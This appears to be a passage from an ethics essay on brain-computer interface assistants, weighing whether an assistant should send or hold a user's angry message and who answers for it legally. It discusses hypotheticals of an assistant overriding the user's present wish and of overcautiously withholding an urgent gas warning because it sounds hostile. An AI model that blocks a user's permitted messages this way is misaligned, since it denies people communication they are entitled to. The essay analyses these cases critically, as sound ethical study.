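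Fiduciary duties help less when a person's present wish conflicts with his earlier instruction. A loyal assistant could send the angry message out of respect for the man's autonomy, or hold it out of concern for his welfare, and claim to be doing its duty either way. Human fiduciaries face this conflict too, but a lawyer can talk it over with her client and may have to defend her conduct in court. A guardian model would depend on the same uncertain inferences about the user as the model it supervises, and the same company might train both. For version C, the guardian model would need a more specific rule, such as following the user's standing instructions unless he has withdrawn them in the agreed way.

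### What official and company principles cover

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, protects mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using brain data to monitor employees' productivity and against non-therapeutic use in children. These protections mainly concern whether people agree to the technology and what others may do with their data. They would count against a device that released a user's private rehearsal, as in version B. But the man in version C could have consented to everything his assistant does, and it could still send a message he would reject on reflection.

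AI developers have written principles that address that problem more directly, although for chatbots and software agents rather than brain implants. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes what a person immediately asks for from their deeper goals and wellbeing, and treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also says the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more procedural. Under it, models should ask a question when a wrong guess would cause significant problems, and take care with actions that are hard to reverse.

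The OpenAI approach resembles the rule for acting, asking and waiting, and has the same weakness, because an angry user will confirm when asked. Anthropic's standard of reflective endorsement applies to version C, but a model would have to work out what the man would endorse, and respect for his autonomy might favour sending the message anyway. Neither document deals with input that the user may never have meant to give. An assistant that works from brain signals has to establish first that the input was deliberate, which a chatbot can assume of a typed prompt.

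### Who answers for an unendorsed act

Suppose the angry message contained a threat and the brother went to the police. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that the law should mostly treat what people do through a BCI as ordinary action. The law would have to broaden the idea of an action as a "willed bodily movement", since a paralysed man can send a threat without moving. The change would also benefit BCI users. If the law did not count what they do through a device as action, they might escape blame for threats, but other people could also dismiss their promises and consent.

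According to Rainey and colleagues, BCI action can differ from other action because users have limited control over their neural states and may be unable to foresee what the device will do with them. In version A, the man did nothing that could count as sending a threat, so any fault probably lies with the people who made or maintained the device. In version B, his responsibility would depend on whether he knew that the device often released his rehearsals.

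In version C, he is responsible for the threat because he meant to send it, and the law generally holds people responsible for what they do in anger. Excusing him because he disowned it the next morning would also be an unequal standard, since it would treat him more leniently than other people.

It may be difficult to prove which version occurred. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite the concern that a user and a BCI can be too closely connected for anyone to separate their contributions, and a machine cannot be blamed for its share. A log of the decoded words, the assistant's changes and any confirmation would help, but it would also contain extremely private data.

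The man could also have a complaint based on the assistant's instructions. If the company had promised to hold angry messages until morning and its software sent one anyway, he would have a grievance against the company, but he would still have to answer to his brother. Conversely, if he wrote angrily at two in the morning to warn his brother that the gas was on, the assistant might hold the warning because it sounded hostile. He would have done everything he could to send it, so the company would have to explain why its software had no exception for emergencies.
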